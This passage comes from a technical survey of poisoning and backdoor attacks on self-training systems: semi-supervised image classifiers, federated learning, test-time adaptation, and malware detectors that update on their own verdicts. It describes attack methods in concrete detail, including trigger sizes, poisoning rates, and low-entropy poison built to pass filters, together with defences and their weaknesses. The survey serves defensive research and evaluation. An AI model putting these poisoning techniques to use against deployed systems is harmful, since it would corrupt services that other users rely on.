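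The pseudo-labels that Connor and Emanuele recorded fit this account. With weak or moderate noise, the share of poisoned images confidently assigned to the target class rose steadily. Then nearly all the rest quickly switched to that class, including some the model had confidently assigned to other classes. The attack's success rate jumped at about the same time. Once the model gives the trigger some weight, it becomes more confident that other triggered images belong to the target class, and their new pseudo-labels increase that weight further. With strong noise, the model confidently assigned most poisoned images to various other classes, and this feedback never started.

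To calculate the noise, the attacker needs a well-trained classifier and therefore many labelled images. Connor and Emanuele got a similar pattern from only a few examples by blending target-class images with images of other classes. The attack was strong but uneven when the other image made up 20% of the blend, consistently strong at 40%, and unsuccessful at 60%.

An attacker can also mix confusing images with clear ones, but too many confusing images can make the attack fail. With "automobile" as the target, replacing 50 of 500 unaltered images with blends containing 55% of another class made the attack much more effective. The attack improved slightly when 25 of the 500 images had noise of up to 32 levels and the rest up to 8, but it failed when 125 images had the stronger noise.

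These attacks also failed when Connor and Emanuele poisoned less than 0.6% of the data, about 300 images, whereas the grid needed only 100. The grid may have needed fewer because it survives cropping better, but the training runs also differed. A trigger does not have to cover the whole image, contrary to what Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest. In one of Connor and Emanuele's tests, a square of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, reached an attack success rate of 94.5%, though a square of 4 by 4 pixels reached only 1.4%.

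### Defences against triggers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested four defences that try to remove the backdoor or prevent it from forming:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the seed labels.
- Fine-pruning first removes parts of the network that clean images do not activate, then fine-tunes the rest.
- Neural attention distillation trains the backdoored model to match the internal activity of a fine-tuned copy.
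- Anti-backdoor learning looks for examples whose loss falls unusually fast and trains the model against them.

The table shows the attack's success rate, in per cent, after each defence:

| Dataset and method | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Attention distillation | Anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FixMatch | 88.1 | 81.5 | 82.6 | 64.0 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ReMixMatch | 84.3 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
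| SVHN, FixMatch | 97.1 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 92.1 | 97.1 |
| SVHN, MixMatch | 83.7 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 84.1 |

Attention distillation helped most, but it lowered FixMatch's ordinary accuracy from 93.5% to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.5% to 82.3% on SVHN. Anti-backdoor learning failed because FixMatch's strong alterations kept the losses on poisoned and clean images nearly equal.

A fifth defence, STRIP, checks inputs to the finished model. It distorts each input heavily and flags it if the prediction hardly changes, since a trigger can keep the prediction fixed. It caught over 90% of triggered images for FixMatch on SVHN, where the backdoor was strongest, but failed in the other three settings.

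*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, the 2025 defence designed for semi-supervised learning, reports much better results. Across several attacks, it cut the average success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. Its first step blurs every image, which weakens fine repeating patterns such as the grid. Its second step replaces ordinary pseudo-labels early in training with complementary labels such as "not a cat". The chance of labelling an image "not class j" is

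(1 − pⱼ) · σ

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and σ is the share of images that get the same prediction for their lightly and strongly altered copies. If the model gives "cat" 0.10 and σ is 0.5, the chance of "not a cat" is 0.45. The idea is that a trigger can easily become associated with one class, but not so easily with the exclusion of every other class.

These two steps cut the success rate from about 90% to 1% but also reduced ordinary accuracy. The third step recovers the accuracy by blending unlabelled images with labelled ones, giving the labelled image at least half the weight. If a triggered bird makes up 30% of a blend with a labelled horse, the target is 0.7 horse and 0.3 bird, so the trigger appears mostly with "horse". Mixup alone is not enough protection, since MixMatch uses it and attacks using the grid still succeeded 96.8% of the time on CIFAR-10.

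The blurring step targets triggers with fine detail. It would probably affect a larger, smoother patch less, so the defence would depend more on the other two steps.

Connor and Emanuele suggest removing images whose pseudo-labels change rapidly, but they did not test this. It might catch the confusing images in their attack, but it would probably miss many unaltered horses, which can keep the same correct label throughout. Carlini's training-record test may have a similar weakness, because horses with the trigger need not form a chain.

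### Triggers without seed labels

A trigger can also disrupt a model trained without seed labels. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* attacks networks that sort images into groups. Such a network makes two altered copies of each image and learns to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other images. A second loss makes the group assignments of the two copies agree. If the trigger survives both alterations, it is an easy feature to match, and images that share it tend to end up in the same group.

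The experiments gave each class its own trigger during training, then put the wrong class's trigger on each test image. The table shows the accuracy of the grouping, in per cent, on two sets of photographs of varied objects and one of dog breeds:

| Dataset | Share poisoned | Without trigger | With wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 5% | 88.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-10 | 20% | 90.2 | 58.4 |
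| STL-10 | 5% | 78.7 | 9.3 |
| STL-10 | 20% | 74.5 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 5% | 40.5 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 20% | 35.1 | 7.2 |

The same triggers barely affected unpoisoned models, so the damage came from training. But the attack used 25 to 100 times the share of poisoned data that the grid usually needed, and it aimed to disrupt the groups rather than produce one chosen answer. Although the attack supposedly needs no labels, these experiments used the true classes to assign the triggers. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) considers a stricter case in self-supervised learning, where the attacker has only unlabelled data.

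As with noise in FixMatch, a moderate trigger worked best. With 10% of ImageNet-10 poisoned, patches 40, 50 and 60 pixels wide reduced accuracy on triggered images to 82.9%, 73.3% and 79.4% respectively. The proposed defence trains the poisoned model to imitate a clean one on manually screened images, about 10% of the dataset. This raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%. However, a defender who has a comparable clean model could use that model instead.

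### Poisoning from participants' devices

In semi-supervised federated learning, a server holds the labelled data and participants hold unlabelled data on their own devices. The server trains a model and sends it to the devices. Each device uses the model to pseudo-label its local data, trains on the confident labels and sends the parameter changes back. The server combines these changes, trains again on its labelled data and starts another round. The server never receives the participants' images, so it cannot check for planted ones.

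*Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* tests several attacks that require different attacker capabilities. In the first, the attacker only plants inputs, adding noisy versions of a known labelled image so that its label spreads to nearby images. This is similar to Carlini's bridge but uses noise instead of blends. The attack makes the model misclassify chosen images without a trigger, so it is not a backdoor.

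The tests used 100 devices, 30 of them compromised, and 10,000 labelled images on the server, far more seed labels than in most of the experiments above. The table gives the success rates with FixMatch, in per cent, when the attacker spread the poisoned data over the 30 devices or put the same amount on one:

| Poisoning rate | MNIST, 30 devices | MNIST, one device | CIFAR-10, 30 devices | CIFAR-10, one device |
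|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84 | 66 | 75 | 58 |
| 1% | 99 | 75 | 94 | 70 |

Spreading the poison across devices worked better than putting it all on one, perhaps because one device contributes only a small part of the combined update. The attack also worked better when each device held images of only two classes. In that setting, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it succeeded 96% of the time on MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10.

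The other attacks require control of the training process on the device, which lets an attacker change pseudo-labels directly, for example from "dog" to "cat", or send the server harmful updates. At a poisoning rate of 1%, changed pseudo-labels lowered overall accuracy by 5.76 percentage points on MNIST and 6.47 on CIFAR-10. Random updates lowered it by about 12 points on each. *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data* concludes that planting inputs is much more powerful, but the comparison is unsound because it measures planted inputs by the share of chosen images misclassified and the other attacks by the loss of accuracy on all images.

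The proposed defence compares each device's accumulated updates with the server's and rejects those that differ too much. It then gives more weight to devices whose models do well on a labelled test set. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to 12%. An attacker who controls the training process could try to keep its updates close to the server's, but none of the tested attacks was designed to do this.

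## Poisoning models that adapt while in use

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on the unlabelled inputs it is asked to classify. An attacker who can send it inputs can therefore influence those updates without access to a training set, and this can affect the answers that other users get. Test-time reinforcement learning updates language models in a similar way.

The method exists because a model trained on clear pictures often fails on blurred or foggy ones. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 93.00% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 64.80% of those with heavy artificial fog and 19.20% of those with very low contrast. After it adapted to 40 batches of 200 such images, its accuracy rose to 85.40% in fog and 84.27% at low contrast.

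### How the model updates

Many of these methods adjust a network's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it. For a signal v, such a layer computes

γ · (v − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are weights learned in training. An ordinary deployed network keeps the μ and σ of its training data. TENT, short for test entropy minimisation, recomputes them from each new batch. It also takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy of its predictions. TENT has no explicit pseudo-labels, but such a step strengthens the class that the model already prefers, as the earlier two-class calculation showed.

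Robust pseudo-labelling (RPL) trains the model using its own top class as the label. Its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the model's confidence in that class, and it approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0. Cong and colleagues set q to 0.8, which makes the step on the top class's logit p^0.8 · (1 − p), compared with 1 − p under cross-entropy. At a confidence of 0.20 this shrinks the step from 0.80 to 0.22, but at 0.95 the two are almost equal. RPL therefore learns less than cross-entropy from doubtful predictions, but about as much from confident mistakes.

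### Two channels from one user to another

An attacker's inputs can affect other people's results through the batch statistics μ and σ. Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 over the genuine inputs in a batch. A genuine input with a signal of 2.5 is then normalised to +0.5, before γ and β are applied. If the attacker supplies a tenth of the batch, and each of those inputs has a signal of 12, the mean rises to 3 and the standard deviation to about 3.1, so the same genuine input is normalised to −0.16. This happens without any change to the weights or any wrong pseudo-label. TENT recomputes the statistics for each batch, so the effect disappears if the next batch contains no poison.

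The weight update is the only channel that involves self-training, and its effects last longer. The model trains on its own answers to the attacker's inputs, and the altered γ and β remain in place for later batches, even those that contain no poison. In the version of TENT that Cong and colleagues describe, the model answers each batch with the new statistics but the old weights, so poison that acts through the weights first affects the next batch.

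### What the attacker knows

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, assume the attacker can see the model's current weights and the other users' inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. They also object that Cong and colleagues send all the poisoned inputs before adaptation begins, although that study includes some tests on mixed streams.

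| | Wu and colleagues | Cong and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Current weights | None; a substitute trained on similar data | Starting weights only |
| Other users' inputs | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Answers to the attacker's inputs | Available from the weights | Not used | Full probabilities |
| Arrival of the poison | In the victim's batch | Mainly before genuine inputs | In separate batches, between genuine ones |
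| Usual amount | 2.5–20% of a batch | Up to 100 images or 40 batches | 50% of the stream |
| Largest change to a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | No limit in the main tests | Usually 0.13 | 0.30 |

Some of Su and colleagues' assumptions are stronger than those of Cong and colleagues. Su and colleagues' attacker starts from the victim's original weights and trains a copy to match the probabilities that the victim returns, while Cong and colleagues' attacker has access to neither the weights nor the probabilities. Half the stream is also a large share to poison in a busy public service.

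### Poison in the same batch

Wu and colleagues picked one genuine image in each batch of 200 and a wrong label for it, then adjusted the poison until the model gave the image that label. The table shows how often this succeeded, in per cent, on corrupted versions of three benchmarks. One version of the model only recomputes its batch statistics, and the other two also update their weights:

| Dataset | Poison in the batch | Statistics only | TENT | Hard pseudo-labels |
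|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.87 | 23.20 | 25.33 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.80 | 83.87 | 84.27 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.73 | 72.80 | 87.33 |
| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.80 | 75.73 | 69.87 |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.47 | 98.67 | 96.53 |

The attack worked best on the model that does no self-training. Wu and colleagues ignored the weight update when they calculated the poison and targeted only the statistics, so these figures provide little evidence about pseudo-labels. The same approach can also raise the error on all the genuine images in a batch. With 10% poison on ImageNet-C, TENT's error rose from 45.45% to 75.01%.

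A defender can mix the batch statistics with those from training, which the attacker cannot alter. In the earlier example, suppose the training data also had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. With 60% of the weight on the training statistics, the genuine input comes out slightly above zero instead of at −0.16. Wu and colleagues combined this mixing with using only the training statistics in the last few layers. With 10% poison on ImageNet-C, this cut the attack's success by about 50% with almost no loss of accuracy, but they warn that attacks with more poison may still succeed.

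### Poison sent in advance

The best-known result from Cong and colleagues is a drop in accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%, or 34.37 percentage points, after only ten poisoned images, which were ordinary images with random noise. They attribute it to a method called TTT in their introduction, but to DUA in their detailed results. DUA keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics and never trains on its own predictions. Ten images were enough because, under DUA's settings, each of the first ten counts for between 6% and 10% of the new average, and together they make up more than half of it. The damage fades as genuine images replace the poisoned ones in the average. In a test on blurred images, 500 clean images brought accuracy back to about 66%, whether 50 or 500 poisoned ones had come before.

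TTT updates its weights by training the model to predict how far each image has been rotated. TTT applies the rotation itself, so the training labels are always correct. A hundred poisoned images still lowered the model's accuracy on blurred images by 36.90 percentage points, to 26.97%.

TENT and RPL, the two methods in the study that do train on their own predictions, lost less accuracy. After 40 poisoned batches, or 8,000 images, accuracy in fog was 12.53 points lower for TENT and 7.73 for RPL. When poison made up 20% of a mixed stream, TENT lost 4.90 points in fog and 11.60 at low contrast.

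### High-entropy and low-entropy poison

Su and colleagues kept the poison in separate batches from the genuine images, so it could affect predictions on those images only through what the model carried over from one batch to the next. They designed two kinds of poison for this setup.

High-entropy poison makes the model unsure. The attacker alters an image until the model gives the image's true class almost no probability and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. Su and colleagues say that such images cause large updates. The two-class formula supports this only in part, because the entropy step is zero when the split is exactly even. The step is largest, about 0.22, at a confidence near 0.82, and falls to 0.007 at 0.999. An image on which the model leans slightly towards a wrong class can therefore move the weights much more than a genuine image the model already classifies with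 near certainty.

An entropy threshold stops most of this poison. Su and colleagues tested one that rejects any prediction with an entropy above 0.05 · ln K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 0.115, so a prediction needs a confidence of roughly 0.98 to pass.

Low-entropy poison passes entropy filters because the model is confident in a wrong class. If an attacker makes it by pushing every image away from its true class, many images end up in the same wrong class. Some adaptation methods give less weight to classes that appear too often, which weakens the attack. Su and colleagues therefore pair each true class with its own wrong class, which keeps the wrong labels balanced, and choose pairs that the model already tends to confuse. For example, ships might become planes and planes might become birds.

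The poison must also resemble genuine images inside the network, or training on it won't affect how the model classifies them. Su and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the poison's internal signals close to those of the unaltered images. For low-entropy poison against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, the penalty raised the error from 20.22% to 54.07%, compared with 19.72% without an attack. It made little difference to high-entropy poison against TENT.

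### Is adaptation more robust than it seemed?

Su and colleagues conclude that it is. The table gives error rates on genuine CIFAR-10-C images, in per cent, when half the stream is poison. Without adaptation, the network's error is 43.81%. The columns for the two earlier attacks show versions that Su and colleagues adapted to their own rules:

| Method | No poison | Wu and colleagues' attack | Cong and colleagues' attack | High entropy | Low entropy |
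|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 26.04 | 33.78 | 73.86 | 54.07 |
| RPL | 21.00 | 21.87 | 22.36 | 72.40 | 51.99 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 18.94 | 23.37 | 29.73 | 45.20 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 18.56 | 17.75 | 18.67 | 34.00 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 19.46 | 19.53 | 24.56 | 26.80 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 17.72 | 16.57 | 17.54 | 18.12 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 17.77 | 18.76 | 17.00 | 19.06 |

EATA and SAR discard uncertain predictions. TTAC uses the class-by-class anchor described earlier. CoTTA uses an averaged teacher and altered copies of each image, and it randomly restores weights. ROID continually mixes the original weights back in.

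The earlier attacks did little harm under these rules, and no attack raised the error of CoTTA or ROID by more than three points. But TENT and RPL ended up far worse than a network that never adapts, so the conclusion depends heavily on the adaptation method. It also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-C, a simple attack that lowers the probability of the true class raised CoTTA's error from 63.02% to 68.83% and ROID's from 53.42% to 59.89%.

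The comparison also puts Wu and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage. The attack distorts the statistics of a batch that the attacker shares with the victim, but here the two have separate batches. The low figures in the third column are good evidence that the attack doesn't last beyond its batch, but not that sharing a batch is safe.

With less poison the damage shrinks, at different rates for different methods:

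| Method and poison | 10% poison | 20% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high entropy | 39.20 | 62.19 | 73.86 |
| TENT, low entropy | 22.44 | 27.60 | 54.07 |
| EATA, high entropy | 19.59 | 20.10 | 29.73 |
| EATA, low entropy | 22.20 | 28.29 | 45.20 |
| SAR, high entropy | 19.33 | 20.74 | 24.56 |
| SAR, low entropy | 19.90 | 21.30 | 26.80 |

At 10%, high-entropy poison still nearly doubled TENT's error, but neither kind added more than about four points to the error of EATA or SAR. Concentrating the poison in a short burst made little difference on average.

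### What each safeguard is worth

To find out why some methods resisted, Su and colleagues started from plain entropy minimisation and added one safeguard after another. These are again error rates on CIFAR-10-C with 50% poison:

| Safeguards | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| Entropy threshold | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| Threshold and altered copies | 24.01 | 20.05 |
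| Threshold, altered copies and averaged weights | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.41 | 20.30 |
| Random restoration by itself | 29.68 | 50.68 |

The threshold halved the error from high-entropy poison but cut the error from low-entropy poison by only about eight points, leaving the model slightly worse than one that never adapts. Requiring the same answer on altered copies of each image helped most against low-entropy poison, probably because the alterations disrupt noise that the attacker fitted to one exact image. Averaging the weights reduced the error by a few more points at most, but little damage remained to prevent by then, so the table can't show how much averaging would help on its own.

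Random restoration gives each weight a 1% chance of being reset to its original value at every update. A weight that poisoning pushes in the same direction at every step therefore drifts, on average, only as far as about 99 steps would take it. Random restoration helped considerably when used alone but added nothing when combined with the other three safeguards.

Su and colleagues did not redesign their poison to survive altered copies. An attacker who expects this safeguard can prepare for it, and a later study suggests that such preparation helps.

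### Triggers in a shared batch

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack on inputs that carry a trigger, such as a patch on an object that a victim's camera records. The attacker knows the model's starting weights but doesn't know which adaptation method is in use and can't see anyone else's inputs. The attack requires the attacker's inputs to be in the same batch as the victim's.

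The attacker prepares the poison on his own images. In each round, he randomly splits them into stand-ins for victims, poison images and bystanders. He adds the trigger to the stand-ins and adjustable noise to the poison images. He then adjusts the noise so that the model gives the stand-ins the target label without changing its predictions for the bystanders. These two aims conflict at almost every step. Treating them as equally important produced a success rate of only 37.65%, so Nguyen and Nguyen prioritized the target label and reached 91.03%.

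Across five adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, 79–96% of triggered images received the target label, compared with about 3% without an attack. FCA, a 2025 attack modified to use triggers, reached 50–63%. The overall mix of predicted classes hardly changed, so an operator who watches only that mix would probably miss the attack.

This weakens the case that earlier work overstated the risk. An attacker apparently doesn't need the current weights or the other users' inputs if he shares a batch with the victim and can get a trigger into the victim's input. However, Nguyen and Nguyen calculate the noise on a model with fixed weights, so their attack, like Wu and colleagues', works largely through the batch statistics rather than through self-training.

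That may be one reason why the entropy filters in EATA and SAR failed to stop the attack, which succeeded 90% of the time against EATA and 96% against SAR with a striped trigger. The filters decide which inputs update the weights, but a rejected input can still count towards the batch statistics. Nguyen and Nguyen argue instead that their poison passes the filter because it has even lower entropy than genuine images.

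Replacing the batch mean with the median should help against extreme inputs. In the earlier example, the median would rise only from 2 to about 2.14 if the genuine signals follow a bell curve. With the median, however, this attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. CoTTA cut the success rate to 13.60%, but it rose to 41.44% when the attacker blurred, cropped and flipped the poisoned inputs. Nguyen and Nguyen credit CoTTA's averaged weights for the initial protection, but CoTTA also averages its answers over altered copies of each input, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

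*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat to federated systems that adapt to each participant's data.

### Collapse without an attacker

An adapting model can also fail on data that nobody has poisoned. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error of 60.25% on such data, compared with 46.23% for the network that never adapted. One older type of poison, which pushes each image towards the next class in the list, lowered TENT's error to 33.87%, perhaps because it kept the predicted classes balanced.

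*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) studies this failure on long streams of ImageNet photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually replaces another. Errors accumulate until the model assigns almost every image to a few classes. The usual remedy is to restore all the original weights at fixed intervals, but this also discards anything useful the model has learned.

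Their alternative resets the model when its predictions become unusually concentrated. It averages the logits over a batch, turns them into probabilities p̂ₖ with the softmax function, and computes

C = Σₖ p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ

With ten classes, C runs from −2.30 for an even spread to 0 when every prediction falls in one class. If C exceeds its own running average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, and the larger the excess, the more layers it restores. The table gives accuracy in per cent at three levels of difficulty. ETA is EATA without its penalty on changing important weights:

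| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.89 | 16.87 | 1.27 |
| CoTTA | 17.50 | 9.83 | 1.52 |
| ETA | 43.24 | 19.03 | 0.32 |
| ETA, full reset at fixed intervals | 49.47 | 39.42 | 9.77 |
| ETA, adaptive partial reset | 51.20 | 41.88 | 17.10 |
| ROID | 49.88 | 40.47 | 12.48 |
| ROID, full reset at fixed intervals | 49.69 | 40.05 | 15.41 |
| ROID, adaptive partial reset | 51.41 | 42.80 | 22.21 |

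CoTTA resisted poison better than almost any other method in Su and colleagues' tests, but here it does worse on the easy and medium streams than a model that doesn't adapt at all. As with Mean Teacher, averaging only delays errors, and these streams are long enough for slow errors to build up. That a model resists a burst of poison is therefore poor evidence that it will stay stable over months of use.

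Resets would also erase poison that has entered the weights, but Lim and colleagues did not test them against an attacker. The balanced low-entropy attack, which swaps classes without concentrating the predictions, could be hard for the adaptive version to detect. An attacker could instead send batches of a single class to force needless resets. This might achieve little, because accuracy improved when Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold to provoke more false alarms.

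## Malware detectors and face recognition that update themselves

Malware detectors and face recognition systems are likely to receive hostile inputs even when nobody is trying to poison their training data, because malware authors disguise their files and impostors try to pass as other people. If such a system trains on the inputs it has accepted, an attacker who fools it once can also change what it accepts later.

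### Why malware detectors go out of date

A malware detector classifies program files as malicious or harmless. Many do this without running the file, using features such as the permissions an Android app requests or the network addresses in its code. These features become less informative as software changes, a problem called concept drift. Harmless apps change when Android adds new functions, but malware changes more. Alam and colleagues, who developed ADAPT, distinguish changes in the features, in the share of malware, and in the relation between features and labels. Security researchers call all of these concept drift because they are hard to separate in real data.

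*Transcending Transcend* (2020) studied when to reject an ageing detector's predictions, using 259,235 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. A detector trained on apps from 2014 became worse than random guessing in under a year.

Retraining on new files would help, but true labels arrive late. Automated analysis runs each suspicious file in an isolated environment, which creates long queues, and human analysts are even scarcer. *Transcending Transcend* cites an estimated labelling capacity of 80 files a day. The detector's own verdicts are attractive as pseudo-labels because they are available immediately, without further analysis. But a detector can get worse by training on its own wrong verdicts, which the malware literature calls self-poisoning.

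### DroidEvolver and its re-examination

DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, needs no true labels after its initial training. It combines five linear models and handles each new app as follows:

1. Each model gives the app a score. The system compares this score with those of earlier apps of the same class, which it keeps in a small buffer.
2. If the share of buffered apps with higher scores falls outside a preset range, the system treats that model as out of date for this app and ignores its vote.
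3. The weighted vote of the remaining models becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The outdated models train on that label.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained the malware detector DroidEvolver on 6,286 apps from 2011 and tested it on 57,539 apps from the next five years. They reported an F1 score of 95.27%, which fell by only 1.06% a year on average. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, with recall, the share of malware that the detector flags.

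Malware made up 51% of their dataset, about five times its share in the data for *Transcending Transcend*. The difference affects both the score and the pseudo-labels. Suppose a detector finds 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files. For 1,000 files it gives these results:

| | 50% malware | 10% malware |
|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Harmless files flagged | 25 | 45 |
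| Malware missed | 25 | 5 |
| F1 | 95% | 79% |
| Wrong labels among those saying "malware" | 5% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but with realistic data nearly a third of its "malware" labels are wrong. A system that trains on those labels starts with much worse targets than the balanced test suggests.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, removed this and other sources of bias from the evaluation. They found flaws in how DroidEvolver generates pseudo-labels and trains on them. Its performance declined rapidly as it poisoned itself. Alam and colleagues describe the decline as sudden and severe, and name the unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps as one of the biases.

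The voting procedure can spread an error from some models to all of them. Suppose three models call a new banking trojan harmless and two correctly call it malware, but those two have unusual scores. DroidEvolver ignores their votes, labels the trojan "harmless" and trains them on that label. All five models may then misclassify the next version of the trojan, with no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

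Another test suggests that the collapse can be delayed. *Transcending Transcend* reports that DroidEvolver was mediocre but fairly stable for 20 months on data with about 10% malware, then deteriorated over the last four months as its pseudo-labels got worse. In every month, the check for outdated models rejected more correct predictions than it kept, perhaps because the small buffer did not represent the wider population of apps. This test is not fully independent of Kan and colleagues' work, since Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Cavallaro worked on both studies.

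Kan and colleagues also proposed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and tested how much pseudo-label noise the update procedure could tolerate. They still consider pseudo-labelling promising where labelling capacity is limited, provided that the system trains only on high-quality labels.

### MORPH

Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues (2024), in *MORPH*, tested DroidEvolver++ on Android apps from 2019 to 2021. Its average F1 was 23.3%, and updating on pseudo-labels had lowered the score by 2.65%. Most of the weakness was therefore present without self-training, and the researchers say that linear models generally cope poorly with drift. Self-poisoning alone does not explain the fall from DroidEvolver's original 95% to scores like this one.

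MORPH replaces the linear models with a neural network. Each month it randomly selects files that the network labels as malware with a confidence above 0.6, then takes an equal number that the network labels as harmless, starting with the most confident. Alam and colleagues argue that drift mainly makes detectors miss malware, so an uncertain "malware" label is usually right and often identifies a new kind of malware, while a file with an uncertain "harmless" label may be a new threat. Half of every training batch still consists of files with their original human labels.

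On the Android data, MORPH averaged an F1 of 53.8%, more than twice the score of DroidEvolver++. Compared with the same network without updates, it raised F1 by 4.07% and cut the rate of missed malware by 14.78%. On EMBER, a collection of Windows program files, F1 rose by 0.83% and the rate of missed malware fell by 5.74%. Alam and colleagues observed slight self-poisoning towards the end of the Android test.

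Updating an initial EMBER model trained on only five malware families raised F1 by 36.6% but also increased false alarms, especially in later months. But if the starting model recognises no member of a new family, MORPH has no correct pseudo-labels to learn that family from. The same limit applied to the isolated block of snowy cats in the earlier example.

### ADAPT

ADAPT also sets a lower confidence threshold for malware than for harmless files, but adjusts both thresholds each month. Let τ be the base threshold for a class, μ the average confidence of the current files that the model assigns to that class, and λ a number between 0 and 1. The new threshold is

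λ · μ + (1 − λ) · τ

If the base threshold for harmless files is 0.97, the model's average confidence on them is 0.93 and λ is 0.5, the new threshold is 0.95. In one Android test, the best base thresholds for harmless files were 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the type of model, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for malware.

The method then combines the selected files with the original labelled data. It adds altered copies, made by replacing some features with values from other files of the same class, and discards any copy that the model no longer assigns to that class. It also uses mixup to reduce overconfidence. Tree-based models retrain from scratch, so last month's pseudo-labels affect the new model only through the old model's predictions. Neural networks continue training from their previous parameters, which can carry old errors over directly.

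Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT with several kinds of model. The table gives results for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Each entry shows the percentage of malware detected, followed by the percentage of harmless files wrongly flagged, averaged over the test months or weeks:

| Dataset | XGBoost, no updates | DroidEvolver++ | XGBoost with ADAPT | XGBoost, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
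| Android, Drebin features | 34.4 / 0.66 | 52.9 / 7.84 | 43.4 / 0.24 | 58.8 / 0.52 |
| Android, APIGraph features | 57.3 / 0.97 | 34.4 / 0.33 | 77.8 / 2.26 | 82.4 / 0.67 |
| Windows, BODMAS | 98.8 / 0.30 | 98.2 / 15.1 | 99.4 / 0.24 | 99.4 / 0.21 |
| Windows, EMBER | 88.6 / 3.58 | 77.2 / 24.9 | 91.3 / 4.45 | 89.9 / 3.46 |
| PDF files | 96.8 / 0.14 | 99.7 / 19.3 | 98.0 / 0.10 | 99.0 / 0.09 |

ADAPT detected more malware than the fixed model on every dataset, but it still missed more than half of the malware on Drebin and more than doubled the false-alarm rate on APIGraph. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. On PDF files, for example, DroidEvolver++ found almost all the malware but also flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless files.

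Another self-training method, adaptive random forest, failed in opposite directions on two datasets. On EMBER it labelled nearly every file as malware, detecting 98.2% of malware but also flagging 91.8% of harmless files. On PDF files it labelled most files as harmless, flagging only 0.01% of harmless files but missing 80% of malware. Alam and colleagues attribute the poor EMBER results of DroidEvolver++ and adaptive random forest to self-poisoning and sensitivity to threshold settings.

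Alam and colleagues' error analysis also weakens the reasoning behind MORPH. On APIGraph, "malware" pseudo-labels were wrong more often than "harmless" ones, and the problem grew over time, especially after four years. They attribute this to the lower threshold for malware. Accepting doubtful "malware" verdicts can therefore help the detector keep up with new threats, but it also trains the detector to flag harmless apps. They also report that MORPH has a high false-alarm rate.

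Separate thresholds for each class mattered least for XGBoost, the best-performing type of model. When Alam and colleagues used the same high fixed threshold for both classes, the rate of missed malware rose from 26.6% to 31.2% for a random forest and from 21.4% to 25.1% for a neural network, but only from 16.0% to 16.8% for XGBoost. Removing mixup raised the neural network's rate to 27.8%. These comparisons cover only six months of the APIGraph test, so they can't show how well each component prevents slow self-poisoning, which appeared much later in the full test. A method called Insomnia, for example, stayed fairly stable for two years before declining sharply.

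### A few human labels

Active learning, in which people label selected files, gives a detector the outside evidence that pseudo-labels lack. Alam and colleagues allowed 50 human labels a month on Drebin. XGBoost's F1 was 62.5% when the files were chosen at random and 81.3% when they were the ones it was least certain about. Adding ADAPT raised it only to 81.7%, so the choice of files to label mattered far more than the pseudo-labels. In the earlier Drebin results, even true labels for every file gave an F1 of only 68.3%, so the two set-ups must differ in some other way and their scores are not comparable.

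On APIGraph, adding ADAPT to active learning cut the rate of missed malware from 15.8% to 9.55%, while the false alarm rate rose from 0.36% to 0.79%. For MORPH, alternating monthly between human labels and pseudo-labels gave results comparable to using human labels every month, with half the labelling work.

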